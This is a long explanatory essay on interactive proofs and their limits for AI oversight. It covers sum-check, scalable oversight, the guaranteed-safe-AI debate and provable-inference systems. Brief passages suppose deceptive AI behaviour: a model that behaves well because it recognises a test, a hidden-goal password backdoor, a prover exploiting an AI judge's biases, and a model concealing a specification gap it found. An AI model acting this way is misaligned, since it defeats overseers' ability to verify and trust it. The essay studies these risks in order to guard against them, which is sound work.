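# What Interactive Proofs Can and Cannot Certify in AI Oversight

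## What is an interactive proof?

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which one party, the verifier, decides whether to believe a claim made by another party, the prover. The prover may know more than the verifier or compute much faster, and the verifier does not trust it. The verifier uses randomness to ask questions that the prover cannot predict, chosen so that a prover defending a false claim will probably answer at least one incorrectly. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai introduced a closely related one the same year. It developed within cryptography and computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory are needed to solve problems. AI safety researchers have since adopted the idea because an AI model may also do work that its overseers cannot check for themselves.

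### The two-ball test

A colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him. A friend with ordinary sight tells him that one is red and the other green, and he wants to check whether this is true. He puts the balls behind his back and tosses a coin where she cannot see it. If it lands heads, he swaps the balls between his hands; otherwise he leaves them as they were. Then he holds them out again and asks her whether he swapped them.

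If the balls differ in colour, she can see the answer and is right every time. If they are identical, nothing she sees depends on the coin flip, so she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, whatever method she uses. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence, but twenty in a row are strong evidence, because the probability of that with identical balls is 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. This is the chance that a false claim passes the test. The chance that a claim is false given that it has passed also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

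The man is the verifier here and the friend is the prover. Goldreich (2007), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, states two guarantees that any such test must give. Completeness means that if the statement is true, the verifier accepts after talking to an honest prover, one that follows the protocol. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever strategy the prover follows. Repeating the test k times cuts the chance of accepting a false statement to at most 1/2ᵏ. The course notes in MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) instead require acceptance with probability at least 2/3 for true statements and at most 1/3 for false ones, but the choice of numbers makes little difference because repetition pushes both errors towards zero. Unlike completeness, soundness has to cover every possible prover, including those with tricks that nobody has thought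 of.

Both guarantees refer to a set of true statements, which complexity theorists call a language. For the two-ball test, the language is the set of all pairs of balls that differ in colour. This set must be fixed before the conversation starts, so nothing the friend says can change whether a pair belongs to it.

The test can show that the balls differ, but a failed test does not show that they match. If the balls differ and the friend wants the man to think they are alike, she can answer at random. The definition of an interactive proof allows for this. Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that an interactive proof for a language must supply convincing proofs of true statements but need not supply convincing refutations of false ones.

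The man needs the coin to make his swaps unpredictable. If he swapped the balls on every second turn, the friend would soon notice the pattern and could answer correctly even if the balls were identical. Goldreich argues more generally that a prover who can predict all the verifier's questions can write down the answers beforehand in one document, so the conversation adds nothing to an ordinary written proof. In the two-ball test, the coin must also stay secret after the toss, since a friend who saw it would know the answer without looking at the balls. Not every interactive proof needs this secrecy. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any proof with secret coins can be converted into one where the prover sees each coin as soon as it lands but still cannot predict the next toss. The conversion gives the verifier moderately more work.

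### The same test for graphs

Mathematicians use the two-ball test on graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs, G₁ and G₂, are not isomorphic. One round of the protocol runs as follows.

1. The verifier secretly picks G₁ or G₂ at random.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random, which produces a new graph H, and sends H to the prover.
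3. The prover replies "1" or "2", naming the graph from which H came.
4. The verifier accepts the round if the reply matches its secret choice.

For example, G₁ and G₂ might each have four points and three lines, with the points of G₁ forming a chain and one central point of G₂ joined to the other three. Shuffling the labels does not change how many lines meet at each point, so an honest prover can check whether H has a point with three lines and name the right graph every time. If G₂ is instead a chain with its labels in another order, a shuffled copy of either graph is equally likely to be any labelled chain. H then contains no information about the verifier's choice, so the prover can only guess.

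The answer is easy to see with four points, but seldom with large graphs. Two graphs of 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings between their labels. The prover can show that the graphs are isomorphic by stating one matching that works, but to prove that they are *not*, it would have to rule out every matching. Goldreich points out that nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of non-isomorphism. The verifier doesn't need one when it uses the protocol.

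### Why checking can cost less than finding

The simplest case needs no interaction. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to its start. Finding one may take a long search, but anyone given a proposed route can check it by following it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) use this example in *Delegating Computation* to illustrate NP, the class of problems whose true statements have short written proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. No one has proved that checking is easier than finding across NP; this conjecture is called P ≠ NP. Goldreich says the results he surveys are interesting only if it is true.

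The graph protocol also saves work because the verifier chooses a graph before shuffling it, so it already has the answer to its question. It can check the reply with a single comparison, however hard the question was for the prover. The verifier doesn't need to be able to tell the two graphs apart, just as the colour-blind man doesn't need to see red. He also doesn't learn which ball is red, which is an example of a property called zero knowledge.

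### What IP = PSPACE means

The class IP contains every language that has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of languages that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

That class is very large, because a computer can reuse its memory and so run a very long computation in a small amount of it. Consider a board game that lasts 100 moves, with two options at each move. A program can work out whether the first player can force a win by playing through every possible game, one at a time. It needs to store only the current line of play and a few notes on each move. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ lines of play, and at a billion a second the program would run for about 40 trillion years. Shamir's theorem means that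 a prover who knew the answer could convince a verifier of it in a conversation of manageable length, even though the verifier could never work through the games itself.

The equation also means that no statement outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier. As Goldreich sketches the argument, a computer with polynomial memory can work out how the best possible prover would play against a given verifier, determine whether that prover would succeed, and so decide the statement without a prover.

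### The sum-check protocol

The main tool in the proof is the sum-check protocol, which reduces verifying a sum with a huge number of terms to a few random checks.

The first step turns logic into arithmetic. Suppose the prover claims that no setting of a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. "False" becomes 0, "true" becomes 1, "or" becomes addition, "and" becomes multiplication, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The formula is now a polynomial that equals 0 on each setting that makes the formula false and is positive on each setting that makes it true. For instance, "x and not x" becomes x(1 − x), which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The prover's claim is now that the polynomial sums to zero over all settings. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

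All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers below some prime, with results wrapping round when they reach it. The gain from the translation is that the variables can now take values such as 5, which mean nothing in logic but make perfect sense in a polynomial. With a polynomial f in m variables and a claimed total β, the protocol goes like this:

1. The prover leaves the first variable free, adds up f over all 0–1 settings of the others, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in one variable.
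2. The verifier checks that g₁ has a suitably low degree (its highest power) and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = β.
3. The verifier picks a random number r₁ from the field and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that f, with its first variable set to r₁, adds up to g₁(r₁) over the remaining variables.
4. The parties repeat this for the second variable, the third, and so on. After the last one there is nothing left to add, and the verifier computes f(r₁, …, rₘ) for itself and compares.

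If β is false, the correct g₁ would fail the check in step 2, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. Unless r₁ is one of those points, the prover starts the second round with a new false claim to defend, and each later round works the same way. After the last round, the verifier checks the remaining claim against a value it can compute alone. According to MIT's notes, the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim after all m rounds is at most md/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field.

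A variation on MIT's example shows how a verifier can catch a lie. The example uses the polynomial x + y, which translates "x or y", over the seven numbers 0 to 6. Its true sum over the four settings of x and y is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. In this variation, a dishonest prover claims the sum is 0, meaning that "x or y" can never be true. The honest first message, 1 + 2x, would fail the verifier's check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The prover instead sends 1 + 5x, whose values are 1 and 6. These add up to 7, which wraps round to 0, so the check passes. The verifier then picks 5 at random. The prover's polynomial gives 26 there, which wraps round to 5, while the honest one would have given 4. The prover must now defend the value 5 for a sum that is really 4, so it sends 5 + 2y instead of the true 5 + y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 0, which add up to 5, so this check passes too. The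 verifier picks 3 at random, where the prover's polynomial gives 4. But when the verifier puts 5 and 3 into x + y, it gets 8, which wraps round to 1, so it rejects the claim.

In this tiny field, the prover would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked 0 in either round, and the error bound of 2/7 is too high to be reassuring. Fields used in practice are much larger. For a polynomial in 1,000 variables with degree at most 10 in each, over a field whose size is a 128-bit prime, the chance of error is below 1 in 10³⁴.

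A few checks are enough because polynomials spread errors. If two long computations differ in a single place, a few random checks will almost certainly miss it, but two different low-degree polynomials differ nearly everywhere, so checking one random point is very likely to expose the difference. Thaler therefore describes the translation into polynomials as a "distance-amplifying encoding". Extending the method from unsatisfiable formulas to all of PSPACE also requires handling statements such as "for every reply there is a winning move". The phrase "for every" becomes a product, and long chains of products would make the polynomials' degree too high for a prover to send them. Goldreich's sketch avoids this by first rewriting the formula in a form that keeps the degrees low.

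### Which provers the guarantee covers

Soundness as defined so far holds against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this statistical soundness. A weaker version, computational soundness, holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Thaler reserves the word "proof" for protocols with statistical soundness and calls those with only computational soundness "arguments". In an argument, convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computation, typically because a cheating prover would first have to break a cryptographic scheme.

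People accept the weaker guarantee of an argument because it allows shorter messages. ZKProof (2020), a body that works on standards for such protocols, notes strong evidence that no interactive proof can be succinct for NP statements in general, where succinct means that the communication is much shorter than the ordinary written proof. Arguments can be succinct, and designers often build succinct arguments by combining sum-check with cryptography. An overseer of AI systems who relies on one must assume that the model acting as prover cannot break the cryptography. That assumption may well be safe, but a statistically sound proof does not need it.

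The early theory put no limit on the honest prover's running time, and Babai's version named the prover Merlin, after the wizard. In Shamir's protocol, the prover's work can grow exponentially with the running time of the computation whose result it is proving. A theorem that assumes an unlimited prover is of little use to someone delegating work to a real computer.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum therefore asked for proofs suited to "muggles", the Harry Potter word for people without magic. The honest prover must run in polynomial time, and the verifier must do far less work than the computation itself would take. Such proofs are called doubly efficient. Goldreich's *On doubly-efficient interactive proof systems* requires the verifier to run in time almost linear in the length of the input, which is little more than the time it takes to read it. The verifier needs a tighter limit than the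 prover because, if the prover can find the answer in polynomial time, a verifier allowed any polynomial amount of time could find it too and would need no prover. Although the honest prover is limited to polynomial time, Goldwasser and colleagues keep soundness statistical, so it holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

Their main theorem concerns computations written as circuits, which are layers of simple logical operations in which each layer uses the results of earlier ones. For a circuit with S operations, d layers and an input of length n, the prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, so it grows slowly with S. For a trillion operations, log S (to base 2) is only about 40. The protocol uses sum-check to turn a claim about the output layer into a claim about the layer below it, and repeats this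 until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier can read for itself. The verifier saves the most time when the circuit is wide and shallow, as it is for work that many processors could share. A computation in which every step waits for the one before has about as many layers as steps, so the verifier saves little. The circuit also needs a short description, because the verifier doesn't have time to read it in full.

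A polynomial-time prover can also be too slow to use in practice. Thaler writes that naive implementations of the general theory would have taken a prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. He says such protocols came into practical use in the decade before 2023 but remained somewhat resource-intensive, especially for the prover.

### Models as provers

AI developers face a version of the delegator's problem in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to write long legal contracts. To produce each training label, someone has to judge whether every passage of a contract is correct, and paying a lawyer to read each draft in full would cost far too much. In the paper's scheme, the model is the prover and the human is the verifier.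 The protocol aims to give confidence in the whole document from a few human judgements, made at places the model cannot predict.

The verifier can also be a model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a powerful model that writes code in ways nobody can follow, and a weaker model that its users trust but that could not have written the code. The weaker model questions the stronger one before accepting that the code satisfies its specification, a description of what the code should do. The verifier learns its questions from labelled examples, so low error is a goal of training, whereas sum-check's low error is proved by a theorem.

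The prover can also be the developer of a model. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on held-out data. The buyer can measure the accuracy but doesn't know whether a better model was possible. In this setting, completeness means an honest seller can get the buyer to accept a model close to the best in some agreed class. Soundness means no seller can get the buyer to accept a much worse one, except with small probability. The proof is useful only if checking it takes the buyer fewer resources than training a model would.

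The contract is harder than the other examples in one respect. Chen and colleagues point out that the classical theorems assume a computation with a complete mathematical description, such as a program, but whether a contract is correct depends on human judgement. They model that judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that one can consult but not inspect. Sum-check does not work with such an oracle. Its last step requires the verifier to evaluate a polynomial at a random point, which could be 5, but a lawyer's "yes" or "no" about a clause supplies values only at 0 and 1. This limitation is a large part of why AI safety researchers turned to debate, in which two opposing provers argue before one verifier.

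## What must a claim be like before it can be proved this way?

Dependence on a lawyer's judgement is only one reason an interactive proof may be unable to establish a claim. The definitions of completeness and soundness imply four conditions for proving a claim this way. The claim must be definitely true or false. Its wording must be precise. The verifier must have trusted access to the facts the claim concerns. Finally, some check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the prover answers.

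Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use an everyday example that meets all four. A language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser wants to test this claim without checking every entry.

Soundness concerns only false claims, so it does not apply to a claim that is neither true nor false. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict their model to statements with a definite, decidable truth value that neither party can look up during the conversation. The claim about the schedule qualifies because a finite number of comparisons between times would settle whether it is true.

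The claim must also be precise. Suppose Lee speaks in one session that ends at 10:30 and in another that starts at 10:30. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a conflict allows back-to-back sessions. If the organiser had left this open, she could not tell whether the schedule had passed a check on Lee's sessions, and the model could argue for whichever reading supported its case. She must therefore settle the wording before the questions begin. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, any change to the claim or the records starts a new review.

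The organiser also has her own records of when speakers and rooms are available. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel from 10:15 to 10:45, she can find the conflict by comparing the two entries, whatever the model replies. If she had to get the times from the model, it could report that the panel starts at 10:45, and every check would pass.

For the last condition, the organiser lists the J requirements the schedule must satisfy and draws one at random to check. If there is a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each draw finds a failure with probability at least 1/J. Asking the model to explain its schedule gives no such assurance, because nobody knows how often a schedule with a conflict would come with a bad explanation. Zhang and colleagues let the organiser use explanations to decide what to check next, but don't count them as evidence. They are also wary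 of AI judges with good average records, because such judges tend to favour answers by their position or length, for example, and a prover could exploit these biases.

A known chance of catching an error can still be too small to help. If one requirement out of 200 fails, the organiser needs 598 random draws to cut the risk of missing it to 5%, or 190 if she never repeats a draw, which is almost as much work as checking all 200. Claims that tolerate a few errors take far less work to test. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes a model that extracts a number from each of a million PDF files, and classes the task as hard to verify because checking an answer takes as much work as finding it. That is true of each answer, but the claim that at most 1% of the numbers are wrong can be tested by checking 299 randomly chosen files. If the claim were false, all 299 answers would be correct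 less than 5% of the time.

Some claims that a single error would make false can also be tested with little computation, because one mistake affects many of the possible checks. Suppose a prover claims that table C is the product of A and B, two tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each. In Rūsiņš Freivalds's test, the verifier fills a column r with random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2. The test takes about three million multiplications, while computing C by the ordinary method takes a billion.

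### Cowpox and ugly cars

These examples are about records and arithmetic, and it is less obvious what an interactive proof could do for claims about the physical world. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, discussed this in 2020 in the comments on his post "What Money Cannot Buy". The post argues that people who lack expertise cannot simply buy it, because they can't tell real experts from fakes. In 1774 an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and two children from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a mild disease that dairy farmers knew gave immunity. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in May that year. Wentworth argues that even a large reward would not have saved the king, because he could not tell Jesty from the faith healers and snake-oil sellers.

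Wentworth brought up interactive proofs in the comments, though he noted that they distinguish true claims from false ones, not real experts from fakes. Adam Shimi, who lectured on complexity theory, suggested that they might help indirectly, by convincing a client that a car design was beautiful or a system secure. Wentworth came to doubt this. He held that claims about a computation, which one can verify without observing anything in the world, are fundamentally different from claims about beauty or the physical world, such as a report that milkmaids who have had cowpox don't get smallpox.

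Shimi answered with the two-ball test, which certifies a fact about physical objects, though he granted that the method might not extend to taste. Wentworth liked the example but pointed out that the verifier has to be able to intervene, as the colour-blind man does when he swaps the balls. More generally, the verifier has to be able to run experiments without using unreasonable resources. Wentworth thought a very large range of claims would still qualify.

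The cowpox claim shows the importance of intervention. Suppose Jesty tells the French court that cowpox protects people from smallpox. The claim is either true or false, and a physician could make it precise by defining each disease and saying how long the protection must last. But the court has no access to the facts beyond Jesty's word and the witnesses he chooses to bring. Asking more questions would not help much, because a fraud could prepare the same answers.

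Now suppose the court can experiment. It finds twenty volunteers who have had neither disease, draws ten names from a hat, gives those ten cowpox, and later exposes all twenty to smallpox. The ten who weren't given cowpox fall ill, and the other ten don't. If cowpox had no effect, the same ten would have fallen ill whichever names were drawn, and the chance of drawing exactly the other ten was 1 in 184,756. This figure doesn't depend on anything Jesty says, provided the court itself draws the names, gives the cowpox and diagnoses the smallpox.

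The experiment would also have given ten people a deadly disease, and it would have come too late for a king who was already ill. Its result concerns twenty volunteers, so applying it to anyone else means assuming that they would respond the same way. Wentworth was right that expense matters, but I think "fundamentally different" fits beauty better than cowpox. There is a fact about cowpox that the court lacks access to, and an experiment can supply it, but no experiment can show that a car is ugly until someone has said what would count as ugly.

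### Five claims compared

The same conditions separate five claims that an overseer of AI systems might want to certify.

| Claim | Definite truth value? | Precise? | Trusted access to the facts? | Check with a known chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This program never writes outside its memory" | Yes | Yes, once the programming language has an exact definition | Yes, the code | Yes, if a formal proof exists |
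| "This model scores 80% on this population" | Yes | Yes, once the scoring rule is fixed | Only if the verifier can sample the population | Yes, random sampling |
| "This contract has no clause its client would reject" | Only if the client's answers are stable | No | At a price, by asking the client | Weak |
| "This model has no hidden goal" | Unclear | No | Partly, through the model's weights | None known |
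| "This essay is beautiful" | No | No | No | No |

The memory safety claim meets every condition when the prover can supply a formal proof. A proof assistant, a program that checks such proofs line by line, will reject any invalid proof. But no procedure can decide memory safety for all programs, so some safe programs will have no proof that a given assistant accepts.

The claim about the model's score fails on access if nobody can sample the population. A random sample works well if the population is a bank of 50,000 exam questions and the verifier holds the answers. A model whose true score is 70% would get 80 or more out of 100 random questions right only about 2% of the time. Telling 80% from 79%, however, would take thousands of questions. If the population is everything that users will ask next year, nobody can sample it today, so anyone testing the model has to assume that next year's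 questions will be like this year's.

The contract claim is not precise enough as worded. It doesn't say whether the client sees each clause alone or in context, or before or after taking advice. Zhang and colleagues note that in the protocol of Chen and colleagues, human judgements define what is correct. Using the client's judgements this way would settle the claim's meaning, but the client's mistakes would then count as correct too. Even then, if one of the contract's 300 clauses is bad, checking a single clause at random would find it only 1 time in 300.

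"Hidden goal" has no agreed definition that a verifier could apply. One could substitute a narrower claim, such as "no password of ten lower-case letters makes this model print a particular secret". That claim is precise, but there are about 141 trillion such passwords. If exactly one works, a million random trials have a 1 in 141 million chance of finding it.

An interactive proof cannot establish that the essay is beautiful, because there is no agreed standard of beauty that would make the claim true or false. "Most of these twenty readers call it beautiful" is either true or false, but it is a claim about the readers rather than the essay.

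### Proving the wrong statement

When a precise claim replaces a vague one, it may leave out something that matters. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists, but its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a prover can give a valid proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The difference between what a specification states and what people want is called the specification gap.

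A proof can be sound even when it proves the wrong statement, and strengthening the proof does not correct the statement. Suppose a protocol accepts false statements with probability one in a billion, and the engineers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the specification leaves out something important. Running the protocol for another thousand rounds would reduce the first probability but not the second. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar problem in mathematics, where a system can turn an informal argument into formal steps for a proof assistant to check. The checking is exact, but the formal theorem may not match the original claim. The risk is greater if an untrusted prover also writes the specification, because it can choose a statement that is easy to prove.

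In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation that runs, and reality. He sees a substantial gap between each level and the next, and a proof that a program meets its specification addresses only one of them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, Nora Ammann expects the other gaps to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs. Trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit those carefully.

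### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want formal guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These proofs need not be interactive, but they raise the same questions about precision and access to the facts.

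The main argument for the plan is that developers cannot test every input or every future setting. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and that a deceptive model may behave well because it recognises a test. A proof for all inputs would cover those that nobody thought to try. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, also cites the precedent of aircraft and nuclear power plants, which already have to meet rigorous safety standards. She adds that parties who don't trust one another could each audit the same proof.

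In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. To show that proofs of safety are possible, he describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm a trained network has learned for adding numbers, rewrites it as ordinary code, and proves that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and addition is unusually easy to specify.

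Critics object mainly to the world model. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification in general, but he thinks the plan only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. One of his examples is a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thinks would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Another critic, Andrew Dickson, quoted by Ammann, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers obtained a guarantee that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but the guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself.

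Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, not its exact value. She calls this a sound over-approximation, meaning that the model includes everything that can really happen and perhaps more. If nothing the model includes is harmful, nothing that really happens will be harmful either. She would add a monitor that compares events with the model while the system runs, and hands control to a more cautious backup if the two diverge. The plan also does not need to promise that nothing will ever fail, because the specification can itself include probabilities of harm, as Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply to Dickson.

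Ammann's reasoning is valid, but the looser a model is, the less it can rule out. A model that allows every outcome is certain to be sound but excludes no harm. The dispute is over whether anyone can build a model of a given setting that is loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that this is feasible "risible", and someone asked in another comment for a sketch of how to soundly over-approximate human psychology.

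Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, which shows that a rough model can be useful. But as she acknowledges, the approximation had no certified error bound, so the example doesn't show that a sound model is available.

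The commenter who found the claim laughable also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. I don't think this follows. The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is. But the monitor can prevent harm only if the model's error shows up early enough for the backup to act.

Ammann's programme has changed course. ARIA, the British government agency that funds it, originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind mathematical safety checks, but by May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely. ARIA (2025) had already widened the tools project from controlling physical systems to other areas, including software and hardware verification. The initial focus for applications is now cybersecurity, and Ammann gives urgency and technical promise as the reasons. Software also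 makes the facts much easier to access, because a verifier can have a complete copy of a program but not of a human body.

### Who chooses the questions?

Even with a perfect world model, the overseer would still have to decide what to ask about. Some years after Wentworth's exchange with Shimi, someone suggested to him that a Google DeepMind debate protocol could help expose false experts. He said he had not looked at it closely, but he expected it to miss the main difficulty. He thinks the hard part is to "figure out which questions we should be asking" and what deserves attention, rather than which expert is right about a checkable fact.

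In an example from the same discussion, an expert can show beyond doubt that a lock is easy to pick, but the lock may not be the weakest point of the building. The owner might buy a new lock that resists every attempt to pick it, and a burglar could still come in through the window. The claim that the new lock is hard to pick could meet all four conditions. An interactive proof does not protect against choosing the wrong claim, because the parties fix the claim before the conversation starts.

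One reply in that discussion was that somebody good at defeating locks would probably notice the window too. I think the best reply is the more general point that people can often recognise an omission they would never have thought of themselves. A model can therefore search for cases that satisfy the specification but that the overseer would reject. For the sorting program, it could find that the specification allows an empty list as the answer to "3, 1, 2", which the overseer can check at a glance. Ammann's programme is interested in tools of this kind, which would help people work out what they want and show them hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

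This improves a specification but does not certify that it is complete. Proving the claim "this specification leaves out nothing important" would require a definition of "important" and a check with a known chance of exposing an omission, and in general nobody has either. A model can detect a gap and conceal it, and a second model may miss the same gap, so the overseer still has to judge when to stop looking.

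## Which claims about AI systems can be certified today?

An auditor who gives a model an exam may want to know whether the answers came from the model she asked for, whether a particular answer is correct, whether the model would score 80% on other questions of the same kind, and whether the program that marks the exam works as specified. Researchers have built or designed proofs for all of these claims, but each proof covers a narrower statement than the auditor's question. Proving which model answered also takes far more computation than answering.

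### Which model produced a reply

Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot tell from the reply which model wrote it. The provider may have used a cheaper model, or an attacker on the server may have altered the reply. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a provider prove which model it used without revealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

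*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, reports that a FlashProve proof covers one token (a word or part of a word) by default. The proof establishes that the provider holds weights matching a published fingerprint, and that an integer version of the model, run with those weights on the given text, scores this token highest as the next one. This is a more limited claim than "this model wrote this reply". An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than being the top choice.

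The calculation uses integers because a proof needs exactly one right result. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the order of the steps matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they handle at once. Solberg points out that if this changes a single token, every later token changes too.

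A provider produces a proof in several steps.

1. It publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, once for each model.
2. For each request, it runs the integer model and commits to the intermediate results in the same way.
3. It works out which random positions in this committed data it has to open for inspection.
4. It puts the opened values into a file, along with the evidence that they belong to the commitments, and sends the file with the reply.

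The commitments rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same string. The provider builds a Merkle tree by hashing each piece of the data, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. The provider can later reveal one piece together with the few hashes that connect it to the final string, and anyone can confirm that the piece was in the data originally committed to. Before hashing, the provider treats the data as values of a polynomial and computes the polynomial at many additional points. As in the sum-check protocol, this lets a verifier expose a lie with high probability by checking a modest number of randomly chosen pieces.

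In step 3, no verifier is present to choose random questions, so the provider feeds everything it has committed to so far into a hash function and uses the output as the questions. It cannot know the questions before it commits, because changing the data changes the questions. This technique, the Fiat–Shamir transform, turns the exchange between provider and verifier into a single file that anyone can check later. It also makes the result an argument in Thaler's sense rather than a proof, because soundness now depends on the provider being unable to break the hash function.

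Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. Solberg's system, Sable, involves different compromises.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens covered | One by default | The whole reply, including how it was sampled and why it stopped |
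| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU | 41 to 65 tokens a second on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time | 21 seconds on one processor thread, 17 on 24 | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The provider has to commit to Maverick's weights roughly every 16 million requests, and each commitment takes about 39 minutes. Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. This is still a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite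 comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Checking is also slow in absolute terms. At 110 tokens a second, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of GPU time to prove, and the client needs at least 17 more seconds to check the result. Dividing the nine seconds by 72 suggests that running the model on that text takes about an eighth of a second of GPU time. An auditor with the weights and the right hardware would do better to rerun the model. FlashProve is useful to auditors who have neither, including nearly everyone who uses a commercial model.

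The integer version creates a practical problem because providers do not normally serve it. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top choice differed from that of the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Even at the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in floating point matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider who wants to give strict proofs would therefore have to serve the integer model.

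Using an integer version of a model may reduce its quality somewhat. Solberg tested Sable's own integer model and found that it chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original. Two common 8-bit versions of the same model lost at most 0.2 points.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes keeping ordinary floating-point serving unchanged. The provider records what the model computed, and the proof checks randomly chosen blocks of that computation, allowing for rounding. This keeps the served model and the proved model the same, but random checks can miss small amounts of cheating. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that the cheats likely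 in practice, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, would make nearly all the blocks wrong.

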